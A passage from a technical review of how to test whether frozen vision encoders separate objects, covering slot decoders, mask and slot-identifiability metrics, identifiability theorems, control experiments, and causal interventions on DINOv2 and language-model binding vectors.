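The number of slots, K, is usually set to the largest number of objects in any scene plus one slot for the background. Saanum and colleagues gave their slotted models 6 slots for videos with five cubes and 11 for videos with up to ten objects. With fewer slots than objects, some slots have to hold more than one object. With many spare slots, the decoder can lower its error by splitting large objects. Photographs have no correct K, because a bicycle can reasonably be one object or a frame and two wheels. The choice still matters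 for photographs, since it affects whether DINOSAUR keeps objects whole. Results at several values of K are more informative than only the result at the best value.

Head size can be varied similarly, by comparing a linear head, a head with one hidden layer and a head with two, all with the same decoder. If only the largest head separates the objects, it probably does some of the separating itself, beyond rearranging parts that the code already keeps distinct. Results from a Slot Attention head are hard to interpret, because it repeats a nonlinear grouping step several times and could group patches by colour alone.

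Slot length also matters, because a long slot can hold the whole code. The CWM's code has 50 numbers, and 64 is a common slot length. A head could therefore copy the entire code into every slot and add a number to each copy, such as 1 for the red cube and 2 for the blue one. The decoder would use that number to decide which cube to draw. The renderings and masks would be perfect, even though every slot described the whole scene. Slots of four to eight numbers would be a much stricter test, because they are too short for a copy of the code but long enough for the position of a cube with a fixed colour.

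A more powerful decoder can also lower the reconstruction error while separating objects less well. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* compares a small network that renders each slot separately with a transformer that reads all the slots together. The table gives results on MOVi-C, a set of simulated scenes with realistic objects. Mean best overlap pairs each true object with its best-fitting mask and divides the area shared by the object and mask by the total area covered by either.

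| Decoder | Adjusted Rand index | Mean best overlap | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one slot at a time | 66.0 | 35.0 | 0.24 |
| Transformer, all slots together | 55.7 | 42.4 | 0.14 |

The transformer cut the error by about 40% and produced tighter masks, but it split single objects across spare slots. On photographs, it also tended to put several objects of the same class in one slot. The small network is the better choice for testing a frozen encoder because it can't use information from other slots when it decodes one.

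### How the separation fails

In one common failure, a single slot reconstructs the entire image while the others stay nearly empty. The reconstruction can still be excellent. The cause is usually that the slots are too long or the decoder is too powerful, and the simplest remedy is to shorten the slots.

Slots can also divide the image by location, as in DINOSAUR's stripes. In a scene with few objects, this can look like success if each object happens to sit in its own region. One test is to move an object across the image. A slot that represents the object follows it, whereas a slot that represents a region loses it at the region's edge. Dividing the image into regular blocks is a good baseline. On two sets of simulated scenes, *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* found that a Slot Attention model trained on pixels segmented objects about as well as blocks that ignored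 the image.

An object's appearance or its representation can be fragmented across slots. If two slots each draw half of a sphere, this is visible in the masks. Fragmentation of the representation is harder to see. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) uses the term "representation fragmentation" for an object whose information is spread over several slots. For example, one slot might draw the sphere, while a probe can read the sphere's material only from another slot whose mask is almost empty.

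### Scoring the masks

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares the predicted masks with the true objects by counting pairs of pixels. Each pixel first goes to the slot with the largest mask. Let T be the number of pairs of pixels, A the number of pairs that lie on the same true object, B the number that lie in the same slot, and S the number that do both. Then

E = AB / T

ARI = (S − E) / [½(A + B) − E]

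E is the number of pairs expected to match by chance. Suppose a scene has two objects of 100 pixels each, and the decoder splits one of them into equal halves. There are T = 19,900 pairs of pixels, of which A = 9,900 lie on the same object. The slots contain 100, 50 and 50 pixels, so B = 7,400 pairs lie in the same slot. All of these pairs are also on the same object, so S = 7,400. E is then 3,681 and the ARI is 0.75. The table gives the scores for other masks in this scene.

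| Masks | ARI |
|---|---|
| One slot per object | 1.00 |
| One object split in half | 0.75 |
| Both objects split in half | 0.50 |
| One slot covers both objects | 0 |
| One slot covers the top half of both objects, another the bottom half | About 0 |

Researchers usually leave the background out when they calculate ARI. A slot that covers an object of 100 pixels and 300 pixels of floor therefore doesn't lower the ARI, although its overlap score is 100/400, or 0.25. Dittadi and colleagues found that Slot Attention had a high ARI but much lower overlap scores on three datasets, because it spread the background over many slots. They say ARI doesn't penalise splitting an object between slots, but the second row of the table shows a mild penalty when the object is in the foreground.

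Overlap scores and ARI both measure which pixels each slot draws. A head that copied the whole code into every slot could still get a perfect score on both, so the slot vectors need a separate test.

### Matching slots to objects

Matched property prediction tests the vectors by running the same small probe on every slot and pairing its predictions with the true objects to minimize the total error. With 11 slots and 11 objects there are about 40 million matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

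This score can miss leakage, meaning information about one object in another object's slot. Suppose two models each have two slots, and a separate probe predicts each object from each slot. The table gives R² for each slot-object pair.

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Model P, slot 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Model P, slot 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Model Q, slot 1 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Model Q, slot 2 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

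In both models, the best matching pairs slot 1 with A and slot 2 with B. Model P has a higher average than Model Q (0.925 versus 0.85), but P's first slot also explains 60% of the variance in object B. An engineer who edited that slot to move object A might move B as well.

Brady and colleagues designed the slot identifiability score to penalise this. In its simplest form, it takes the average R² for the matched pairs and subtracts the average of the best R² that each slot achieves for any other object:

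Model P: (0.95 + 0.90)/2 − (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.925 − 0.35 = 0.575

Model Q: (0.85 + 0.85)/2 − (0.00 + 0.00)/2 = 0.85

The ranking is now reversed. If the head had copied the whole code into every slot, the two averages would be nearly equal and the score would be close to zero.

For images, where the order of the slots changes from scene to scene, Brady and colleagues fit one readout to the best matching and another to the second-best. The second readout can get a positive score even from perfect slots, simply by choosing favourable matchings. They therefore run it on the true object properties as well and use the result, S₂*, to rescale both terms:

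score = (S₁ − S₂*)/(1 − S₂*) − max[0, (S₂ − S₂*)/(1 − S₂*)]

S₁ is the score for the best matching, and S₂ is the score for the second-best. If Model P's S₂* were 0.2, its corrected score would be 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72 instead of 0.575.

Brady and colleagues applied this score to three slotted models trained on scenes of two to four flat shapes. Each shape had five properties, and each slot had 16 numbers. All three models leaked, including those whose slots described their own objects well. Brady and colleagues suggest that the slots' spare capacity held information about other objects, which the decoder did not use. A slot head on a frozen encoder is at least as vulnerable to this problem, because its input is the code for the whole scene.

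The subtraction is unfair when the objects' properties are related, like the positions of the pusher and the block in PushT. For such scenes, Brady and colleagues dropped the second term and reported only how well the matched slots did. Test scenes in which objects vary independently avoid the problem. Another check, which needs no probe, is to change one object, encode both images, and measure how much each slot changes. If the model separates objects cleanly, almost all of the change is in one slot.

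### Scores based on feature importance

*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) measures leakage and fragmentation separately. The method fits a predictor of all the objects' properties from all the slots, then adds up how much the predictor relies on each slot for each object. Completeness is high if each object depends on few slots, and disentanglement is high if each slot serves few objects. Both are one minus an entropy and range from 0 to 1. If every object depends equally on two slots out of six, completeness is 1 − log₆2, or 0.61.

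Dang-Nhu handles the changing order of slots by alternating between fitting the predictor and reordering each image's slots to suit it. The resulting order agreed exactly with one based on overlapping masks in 62% of images, compared with 0.83% by chance. The disagreements could come from poor masks, from slots whose contents don't match the image regions decoded from them, or from the procedure settling on a poor solution.

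The model that scores best on its masks may not score best on its slot vectors. On a dataset of flat coloured shapes, Dang-Nhu found that models with higher ARI tended to have lower object-level disentanglement. IODINE separated objects well in its slots despite a low ARI. Removing a loss term that encourages independent latent units improved the masks but made the slots less separate. Choosing a slot head by its masks alone could therefore select one whose slots separate objects less well.

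Singh and colleagues combine the two kinds of score for models that answer questions about images. They find the slots that most influenced an answer and measure how much those slots' masks overlap with the objects in the question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a right answer based on a slot that covers the wrong object scores close to zero, even though ordinary accuracy would count it as correct. The same idea applies to any probe that reads all the slots together.

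### The single-vector baseline

The experimenter should check how readable objects were in the frozen code before crediting the slots with making them readable. Dittadi and colleagues did this check for variational auto-encoders, which compress an image into a single vector. They gave this vector 64 numbers for each slot a slotted model would have had. Their probe predicted all the objects together, and they matched its predictions to objects either by lowest error or in a fixed order.

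Matching by lowest error can reward a probe that ignores the image. Suppose two objects have independent positions, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the probe always outputs 1/3 and 2/3. Matching assigns the lower guess to the object further left. The average squared error is then 1/18, while the variance of a position is 1/12, so

R² = 1 − (1/18)/(1/12) = 1/3

With n objects and evenly spaced guesses, the same calculation gives (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 0.67 for five objects. The effect is smaller when the matching also depends on other properties. Dittadi and colleagues measured the effect by training a constant output for each dataset and using its score as the baseline.

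Single vectors usually did worse than slots, though not always by much. Colour and size in CLEVR, a dataset of rendered solids, were fairly easy to predict from single vectors, with results well above the constant baseline. For positions in three of the datasets, part of the apparent success came from the matching. Larger probes often made little difference. One exception was the colour of stacked blocks, where a linear probe did no better than a constant output but probes with one or two hidden layers were fairly accurate. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the information is present in single vectors but harder to use.

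The same probe can run on the CWM's 50 numbers and on the slots that a slot decoder produces from them. If it scores higher on the slots, the decoder made the objects' properties easier to read. If it scores equally well on the 50 numbers, the slots weren't needed to find those properties, though the decoder may still be useful for drawing or editing objects.

### Random-encoder and pixel controls

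The random-encoder control repeats the procedure on an untrained copy of the encoder, training a new slot head and decoder for each copy. K, slot length, architecture and training data stay the same, but the learning rate and training time need separate tuning, as with any probe. Reusing the head from the trained encoder would be pointless because it was trained on different features.

A pixel control replaces the code with a simple summary of the image. For the CWM, this could be the frame's first 50 principal components or 50 random weighted sums of its pixels. For patch features, it can be the raw pixels of each patch. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, the same number as a patch feature from a standard base-size vision transformer. The raw patches also need a position encoding, since the transformer's features already contain position information. This control would be especially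 useful on the cubes data, because Slot Attention could probably separate five differently coloured cubes from their pixels alone.

| Input to the slot head | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Code from an untrained copy | The trained parts can separate the objects without the encoder's training |
| Pixels or a simple summary of them | The objects were already easy to separate in the image |
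| Code of a different, randomly chosen image | The score reflects the typical layout of the dataset |

Reconstruction errors aren't comparable across encoders when the decoder reconstructs each encoder's own features. An untrained encoder's features may hardly vary, so even a decoder that always outputs their average would have a small error. ARI and the slot identifiability score are better for this comparison because they don't depend on the scale of the features. If the decoder reconstructs pixels instead, the target is the same for every encoder and the errors can be compared directly.

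Slot models' results can also vary considerably between training runs, so each condition needs several runs. For the CWM, testing four inputs (the trained code and the three in the table) with three head sizes, and five runs per combination, would take 60 training runs. Each run uses a small decoder on simple images, and the frozen codes need to be computed only once. Scores should come from new scenes, including object arrangements left out of the training set.

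## What slot recovery proves about the encoder

When a slot decoder draws each object separately from a frozen code, the encoder may have kept the objects apart, or the slot head may have learned to separate them. Scores for the slots and masks can't settle this, because they depend only on the combined map from image to slots. Let r be any invertible function. Replacing the encoder e with r(e(x)), and letting the head h undo r before it does anything else, gives the same result:

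h(r⁻¹(r(e(x)))) = h(e(x))

Every slot, mask and reconstruction stays the same even if r mixes the objects thoroughly. Two theorems about learning slots without labels lead to the stronger conclusion that a head can succeed on a code with no slot structure.

### The slot-identifiability theorem

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady and colleagues assume that a function f, the generator, renders each image from K slots, each holding the true properties of one object. The generator must be smooth and have a smooth inverse, so different properties always give different images. It must also meet two conditions that define an object.

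The first condition is that f is compositional, meaning that at most one slot affects each pixel in any given scene. The slot that affects a pixel can change as objects move.

The second is that f is irreducible, meaning that no object falls apart into two independent pieces. Let J_S be the matrix of derivatives of a group of pixels S with respect to the object's properties. Its rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires

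rank of J for S₁ and S₂ together < rank of J for S₁ + rank of J for S₂

Suppose a disc's only property is its horizontal position. Each half can change in one way, so each has rank 1. The whole disc also has rank 1, because the halves move together. The disc counts as one object because its rank is less than the sum of the halves' ranks (1 < 1 + 1). If the halves could move independently, the whole would have rank 2, equal to that sum, and the slot would contain two objects.

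According to the theorem, an inference model, which maps images to slots, slot-identifies the scene if it is smooth and invertible and its inverse (the decoder) is compositional. This means that each inferred slot describes exactly one true object. The objects' properties may be correlated, as long as every combination of them is possible.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose a scene contains two discs, each with two coordinates and a size, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. If one slot drew the left half of the first disc and the other drew the right half, each would need all three of that disc's numbers. The first disc would then take up all six slot numbers, leaving none for the second, and the model would not be invertible. This argument fails with longer slots, so the theorem requires the slots to have the same total number of dimensions as the true properties.

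### The theorem for additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved a related result for decoders that render each slot separately and add up the renderings:

x̂ = φ₁(s₁) + … + φ_K(s_K)

Every compositional decoder with continuous second derivatives is additive. But an additive decoder can also let two slots contribute to the same pixel, so the theorem also requires the true generator to be additive and "sufficiently nonlinear", which means that the first and second derivatives of its renderings are linearly independent.

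Two lamps show why. Let a and b be their brightnesses, and let A and B be the images of each lamp alone at full brightness. Then

aA + bB = (a + b) · ½(A + B) + (a − b) · ½(A − B)

If images show two lamps with brightnesses a and b, a decoder can reconstruct every image perfectly from the slots a + b and a − b, even though both slots depend on both lamps. This works because the pixels change linearly with brightness. They change nonlinearly when an object moves, and that nonlinearity can rule out such mixtures.

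Under these conditions, a model that perfectly reconstructs the training images separates the objects locally around every scene. The training scenes must also form one connected set, and each slot's rendering must be one-to-one, for the assignment of objects to slots to stay the same across the dataset. If the scenes fell into two unconnected groups, a slot could represent the red ball in one group and the blue ball in the other.

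Lachapelle and colleagues found that good reconstruction alone was not enough to separate objects in images of two balls. They tested additive and non-additive decoders, with ten training runs each, and both kinds reconstructed the images well. But when the balls moved independently in two dimensions, the score for how well the matched slots predicted their positions was 92.2 out of 100 with additive decoders and 53.9 with non-additive ones.

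Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, derived both results from the single principle that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do. They also extended the theory to some images in which the effects of two objects multiply together.

### Why a lossless code is enough

Neither theorem mentions frozen encoders, so the following argument is an inference from them.

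1. Suppose the frozen encoder e loses no information about the images in the dataset. It is then invertible on those images, and suppose it is also smooth.
2. A head that produces perfect slots must exist. It first recovers the image from the code and then recovers the objects' properties from the image: h(c) = f⁻¹(e⁻¹(c)).
3. The encoder and head together can serve as the theorem's inference model. If the combination is invertible and its decoder is compositional, the slots must match the true objects.
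4. These steps use nothing about the encoder except that it is smooth and invertible. The conclusion is the same whether the encoder separates the objects or scrambles them.

An extreme case is an encoder that only shuffles the pixels. It moves each of the 4,096 values in a 64 × 64 grey image to a new place, using the same shuffle for every image. The encoder does nothing to separate objects, and no fixed set of units belongs to any of them. But a head can undo the shuffle with one linear layer, then process the result like any other slot model and produce slots as good as those from the original image.

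The theorem still applies if the decoder has to rebuild the shuffled code instead of the image, because neither compositionality nor irreducibility depends on where the pixels are. Compositionality concerns which slots affect each pixel, and irreducibility concerns ranks.

Each unit of the shuffled code still depends on only one object at a time. Multiplying the image by a random invertible matrix M removes this property, because nearly every unit then depends on all the objects. A linear layer can also undo M. If the decoder has to rebuild the mixed code, its target is no longer compositional but still additive, since M(φ₁ + φ₂) = Mφ₁ + Mφ₂. The theorem for additive decoders therefore covers this case when its other conditions hold.

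The closest published parallel concerns causal abstraction, which matches a network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map between them. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states, so no information is lost. In their experiments, nonlinear maps perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for identifying who receives something in a sentence, even though those models could not do the task.

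### Which conditions hold in practice

| Condition | Common violation |
|---|---|
| The encoder loses no information | Pooling that drops small objects |
| At most one object affects each pixel | Reflections, transparency and the edges of occluding objects |
| Different scenes give different images | Identical objects, which can trade places without changing the image |
| Properties vary continuously | Cubes that move between positions on a grid |
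| The slots have no spare dimensions | Slots of 64 numbers for objects with a few properties |
| The decoder is compositional or additive | Softmax masks, which make each slot's contribution depend on the others |
| Reconstruction is exact | Any trained model |

Most practical tests violate several of these conditions, but that doesn't make slot recovery evidence about the encoder. The first condition is enough to ensure that a suitable head exists, apart from the ambiguity about identical objects. The others are needed to guarantee that training without labels will find it. Even when those conditions fail, the trained head may still separate the objects.

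Saanum and colleagues, for example, trained a slot decoder on the CWM. The cubes move on a grid, so the theorems don't strictly apply, but the code preserved the cubes' positions, and a flexible decoder could have computed the slots from them.

Brady and colleagues measure how far a decoder is from being compositional. For each pixel, they calculate how strongly each slot affects it, multiply these strengths for every pair of slots, and add up the products. The total is zero only if no two slots affect the same pixel. In three slot-based models whose slots were longer than the theorem allows, the slots generally matched the true objects better when this total and the reconstruction error were both low.

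Spare latent dimensions can badly weaken the separation between slots. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, a transformer auto-encoder trained on CLEVR6 scored 54.8 out of 100 for how far each pixel depended on a single slot. Adding a penalty that discourages unneeded latent dimensions raised the score to 80.3. Adding a second penalty, for pixels that drew on several slots, raised it to 83.8.

### Small heads

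A linear head can't do any nonlinear separation, so if it recovers the slots, each slot is a fixed weighted sum of the code's units. This supports the readout claim and shows that one fixed projection per object is enough. It doesn't fully establish the subspace claim, because a linear head would also succeed on the code (a, b, ab).

A linear head can also succeed on shuffled pixels. If a strip of pixels contains one red dot and one blue dot, a weighted sum of the red values gives one position and a weighted sum of the blue values gives the other. Shuffling the pixels only changes the order of the weights. Something similar might work for five cubes of different colours, so a linear head's success on the CWM would be informative only if the same head failed on the pixels. Varying the objects' colours from scene to scene prevents this, because when both dots are red, any linear readout of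 the red values adds their contributions together.

Linear maps can also combine features that have no causal connection. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows this for causal abstraction. In one task, a linear map made a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Similarly, a linear slot head could fill the slot for PushT's block with information about the pusher. Only scenes where the two move independently would expose this error.

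Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Reporting results for a range of head sizes avoids choosing one. In the language models they studied, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A similar experiment on slots would find the smallest head that reaches a chosen slot score at several stages of training, from the untrained encoder to the finished one. If the untrained encoder needs a head with two hidden layers and the finished one needs only a linear head, training has made the objects easier to separate.

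On ColorShape, a four-layer probe decoded only slightly more binding information than a quadratic one. From this, Huang and colleagues infer that most of the binding information in DINOv2's class token takes a quadratic form, assuming that the four-layer probe extracts nearly all of it.

### Few training scenes

Limiting the training data limits how much the head can learn. A linear layer has to learn where each pixel belongs to undo the shuffle of 4,096 pixels. One hundred scenes constrain the layer along at most 100 of the code's 4,096 directions, so it usually can't learn the full correction. If 100 scenes are enough to recover slots from a trained encoder, the head probably didn't have to learn a complicated unscrambling.

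The separation may still come from the head. Slot Attention's design makes its slots compete for features even before training. Training the head on few scenes limits what it can learn from data, but not what its architecture contributes. Learning from short codes also tends to take fewer examples than learning from long ones, so the comparison should use codes of equal length.

### Untrained encoders and a lossless control

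If the head fails on untrained copies of the encoder, the encoder's architecture, the head and the decoder are not enough on their own to recover the slots. Training the encoder must have contributed something, but it may only have preserved information that the untrained copy lost or made too faint to use. Kutluozen and colleagues found that wide random networks can preserve a great deal of information, but that finding may not extend to a code of only 50 numbers.

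A control that keeps all the object information would help distinguish an encoder that only preserves this information from one that also separates the objects. For synthetic scenes, the experimenter can pass the true object properties through a random smooth function that mixes them into 50 numbers and gives each scene a different code. The experimenter then tests whether a new head and decoder can recover the objects from this mixture.

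| Untrained encoder | Lossless mixture | What the trained encoder's success adds |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Almost nothing about the encoder's training |
| Fails | Succeeds | Training at least preserved the objects, and the head may have separated them |
| Fails | Fails | Training probably made the objects easier to separate |
| Succeeds | Fails | The untrained architecture already keeps the objects in a usable form |

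The result depends on how strongly the random function mixes the properties, so several strengths are worth testing. A linear mixture is a mild test, while a deep random network may scramble the objects more than any real encoder does.

### New combinations of objects

A head may separate the combinations of objects it was trained on but fail on others. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, trained Slot Attention on pairs of flat shapes. Each shape appeared in its full range of positions, sizes and colours, but many pairings never occurred. The slots explained 99% of the variance in the objects' properties for familiar pairings and 81% for new ones.

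An additive decoder that works on familiar pairings provably draws new ones correctly too, as long as it gets the right slots. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the encoder supplies those slots. Making the decoder additive raised the result only from 81% to 83%. When the encoder was also trained on images that the decoder made from recombined slots, the result rose to 92%.

Success on new combinations, unlike success on familiar ones, therefore shows that the rule for reading an object from the code still works when the other objects change in ways not covered by the head's training.

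How much this adds depends on whether the objects interact in the image. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained encoders from scratch on realistic renderings of animals. Every encoder was at least 99.8% accurate on familiar combinations.

| New combination | Accuracy across three models |
|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% to 7.9% |
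| Animal and texture | 53.2% to 64.8% |
| Two animals that never overlap | 95.9% to 99.9% |

Even without pretraining, the models handled new pairs of animals that didn't overlap. If a slot head on a frozen encoder also handles such pairs, that is little evidence about the encoder. A stricter test would use new combinations in which objects occlude each other, or new combinations of objects and backgrounds.

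The paper's theory suggests why these cases are hard. A decoder can generalise if it follows a simple rule that limits how slots interact, and an engineer can build this rule in. The matching rule for an encoder depends on the geometry of the set of possible images, including images the encoder has never seen. A newly trained head is therefore unlikely to follow that rule by chance.

Encoders pretrained on large datasets did much better on new backgrounds and somewhat better on new textures, but their pretraining data may have included many of these combinations. Showing that the encoder itself generalises requires leaving the combinations out of its training data as well as the head's. Withholding them from the head alone is enough if the aim is only to test how a finished code is laid out.

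The test should score the slots as the head outputs them. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues improved their results by adjusting the slots of each new image until the decoder reproduced the image. This is a sensible way to build a vision system, but in this test it would let the decoder make up for what the encoder and head lack.

### When recovery fails

A failed recovery usually produces blurred objects or slots that mix several objects, whatever the cause. The encoder may have lost the information, the head may be too weak, training may have stopped at a poor solution, or K may be wrong. Four further experiments can help tell these causes apart.

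| Experiment on the same frozen code | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Train an ordinary decoder without slots | It can't redraw the objects either | Lost information |
| Train the head on the true object properties, using labels | It fails, but a larger head succeeds | Weak head |
| Restart the unlabelled training from the labelled solution | It reaches a lower loss than before and keeps the objects separate | Poor optimisation |
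| Repeat the original test with other values of K | The objects separate | Wrong K |

The first experiment should measure error on the objects' own pixels, since a small object hardly affects the whole-image error. Even a clear failure is evidence only about the output that was tested. For example, Michalkiewicz and colleagues found information in patch features that probes could barely read from the pooled vector.

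In the third experiment, the slots can also drift away from the true objects while the loss falls. When this happens, the optimiser is working, but a different solution has a lower loss, often because the slots are too long or the decoder is too powerful.

*Slot-RAE* (2026) varied the size of a decoder that used slots made from DINOv3 features. Going from the small to the base size improved object discovery, but the two larger sizes brought diminishing returns and eventually worse slots. *Slot-RAE* suggests that a very large decoder memorises the general layout of scenes and relies less on the slots.

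*Interaction Asymmetry* reports a similar effect with Slot Attention on CLEVR6. Replacing a decoder that renders each slot separately with a transformer lowered the segmentation score only slightly, from 97.0 to 95.4. But the score for how much each pixel depends on a single slot fell from 95.3 to 63.1. Both models used the same encoder design, though someone who saw only the second model's results might have blamed its encoder.

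The lossless mixture of true properties can also help show whether a failure comes from the encoder. If the head and decoder can't recover objects even from a mild mixture that certainly contains them, we can't infer anything about a real encoder from their failure on it. If they succeed on the mixture but fail on the encoder across several head sizes, values of K and training runs, the encoder is the more likely cause. Even then, the encoder may represent each object in a form too complex for any of the heads tried.

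## Testing whether the model uses the object structure

Probes and slot heads can recover objects from parts of the code that the rest of the network ignores. To find out whether the network uses those parts, an experimenter has to change one object's component in the code, run the rest of the network on the edited code, and check whether the output changes as it would if only that object had changed.

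### A two-object world model

For example, a world model might encode the positions a and b of two balls on a line as (a + b, a − b). The first ball moves one step right in every frame until it reaches a wall at position 6, where it bounces back to 5. The second ball never moves. When the balls are at 3 and 1, the code is (4, 2). The dynamics module should then predict (5, 3), which puts the balls at 4 and 1.

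Now suppose the encoder has a third unit that stores a copy of a, and the dynamics module gives this unit zero weight. A probe can decode the first ball's position from the third unit, but changing that unit from 3 to 6 has no effect on the model's predicted ball positions.

Adding 3 to each of the other two units puts the first ball at the wall and leaves the second at 1. The prediction then depends on how the module uses the code.

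| Edit | First two units | Predicted positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 4 and 1 |
| Add (3, 3), and the module uses the first ball's position | (7, 5) | 5 and 1 |
| Add (3, 3), and the module only carries the edit forward | (7, 5) | 7 and 1 |

The result in the last row can occur in world models that predict a change and add it to the current code. Any edit then reappears in the prediction, whether or not the module used it. A good edit therefore changes what should happen next (here, a bounce) as well as where the ball is.

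For a model like the CWM, which has 50 units and no decoder, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect pairs of frames in which only the red cube moves by a given step, and average the signed differences between their codes.
2. Add this average to the code of a new scene and run the dynamics module.
3. Render the same scene with the red cube really moved, and encode its true next frame.
4. Check that the prediction from the edited code is closer to this code than to the codes of the original next frame and of frames in which a different cube moved.

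Step 3 matters when objects interact. If the moved cube now hits the blue one, the blue cube's predicted motion should change too, so a test that requires everything else to stay the same would fail a good model. The CWM predicts about as well as a slotted model, but that doesn't show that its dynamics module handles the cubes separately.

### Random directions and impossible codes

A large enough edit in almost any direction may change a prediction, so the experimenter should repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. But in a code with 50 units, a random vector has on average only 2% of its squared length along any one direction, so it may have no effect just because so little of it lies along the directions the model uses. A stricter control is the difference between the codes of two unrelated scenes, rescaled to the same length. Editing the other object's component is also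 useful, because it should move that object and leave the first one alone.

Edits can also produce codes that no image would produce. In the code (a, b, ab), moving the first object from 3 to 4 by changing only the first unit gives (4, 1, 3), but a real scene with the objects at 4 and 1 gives (4, 1, 4). A model's response to such a code is weak evidence about how it handles real ones. One check is to measure how far the edited code is from the nearest real code, and compare this with the same distance for new, unedited scenes. Another is to replace the first ball's component with its component from a different scene where the ball is in the same place. This swap should change nothing, so any change it causes is a side effect of the edit.

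An edit with no effect doesn't prove that a component is unused, either. If the model stores an object's position twice and can work from either copy, editing one may not change the output even though the model normally uses both.

### Shuffling the same-object signal in DINOv2

Li and colleagues intervened on the same-object signal in DINOv2-Large at layer 18, where their probe decoded it best. They used the probe to isolate the binding part of each patch feature, then shuffled these parts among the image's patches. The later layers processed the altered features as usual.

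They measured segmentation accuracy by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, both for categories (all dogs together) and for individual objects. They also measured the DINO loss, a part of DINOv2's training objective that is low when the network gives matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

| Binding parts shuffled | Category overlap | Individual-object overlap | DINO loss |
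|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Full shuffling cut the score for individual objects by a fifth and the score for categories by a ninth, as expected if the signal helps to tell individuals apart. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used labelled masks to replace each patch's binding part with the average for its object. The score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, and the score for categories fell slightly to 43.6%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the masks put the correct grouping into the features.

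Li and colleagues present the ablation in their abstract as evidence that binding serves the pretraining objective, but they write in their limitations section that they "do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and downstream task performance". The more cautious statement fits the experiment better. They trained new segmentation heads on the altered features, so the overlap scores measure what the new heads can extract rather than what the pretrained network uses. The DINO loss avoids this problem because it comes from the pretrained network itself. But they report no control that shuffles another part of the features, and shuffling any equally large part might raise the loss as much.

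A sharper control would shuffle the binding parts only among patches of the same object. This should do almost no harm if the binding parts are tags shared by the whole object. If it does as much harm as the full shuffle, the probe must have isolated something else, such as each patch's exact location.

Li and colleagues also found that pairs of patches with a strong same-object signal tended to attend to each other more in the next layer. They show correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 for the middle layers, so the signal accounts for about 3% to 4% of the variation in attention. They interpret this as evidence that the model uses the signal. But the signal and the attention both come from the same patch features, so they could be correlated even if attention depended on something else, such as similar colours.

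### Removing the heads that follow outlines

Tartaglini and Lepori intervened at an earlier stage to find which attention heads help create the same-object signal. They compared how strongly neighbouring patches attended to one patch on the edge of a blob when it completed the outline and when it was rotated to break the outline. The heads that responded much more to the unbroken outline, which they call continuity heads, were mostly in the first four layers. The same heads tended to show this difference for blobs, thin curves and photographed objects. Two untrained networks had no continuity heads beyond the first layer.

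For each layer they probed, they took the five earlier heads with the highest continuity scores and replaced each head's output with its average, which removes any information about the particular image. They then compared the loss of probe accuracy on intact blobs with the loss on scrambled ones:

selectivity = drop on intact blobs − drop on scrambled blobs

If accuracy falls by 10 points on intact blobs and by 4 on scrambled ones, selectivity is 6 points. A positive value suggests that the heads contribute something specific to continuous outlines, beyond any general effect on the network's performance.

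As a control, they removed 20 random sets of heads for each layer, matching the number taken from every earlier layer. This is a good control because removing early heads tends to do more damage than removing late ones. Across the seven models, the continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer, but not in all of them.

An effect in only one layer per model is weak evidence. Tartaglini and Lepori plot the range that contains the middle half of the random sets. Five heads with no special role would land above that range a quarter of the time in any one layer, so they would probably do so in at least one layer of a 12-layer model. However, many models have more than five continuity heads, so some random sets probably included a few, which would make the effect look smaller. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

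The experiment also measures only probe accuracy. It gives some evidence that continuity heads help build the same-object signal, but it doesn't test whether the network uses that signal.

### Swapping binding vectors in language models

The clearest demonstration that a model uses binding information comes from text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short passages about where people live, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to pair Bob with Thailand. They proposed that it does this with binding vectors, which are tags it adds to the activations of each name and country. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another.

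If the tags are added to the content, averaging can isolate them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations for the first country mentioned across many passages, did the same for the second country, and subtracted one average from the other. The countries' content averages out, leaving the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand should swap the tags, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

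The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the original, correct answer.

| Tags swapped | First person | Second person | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Countries | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| Names | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

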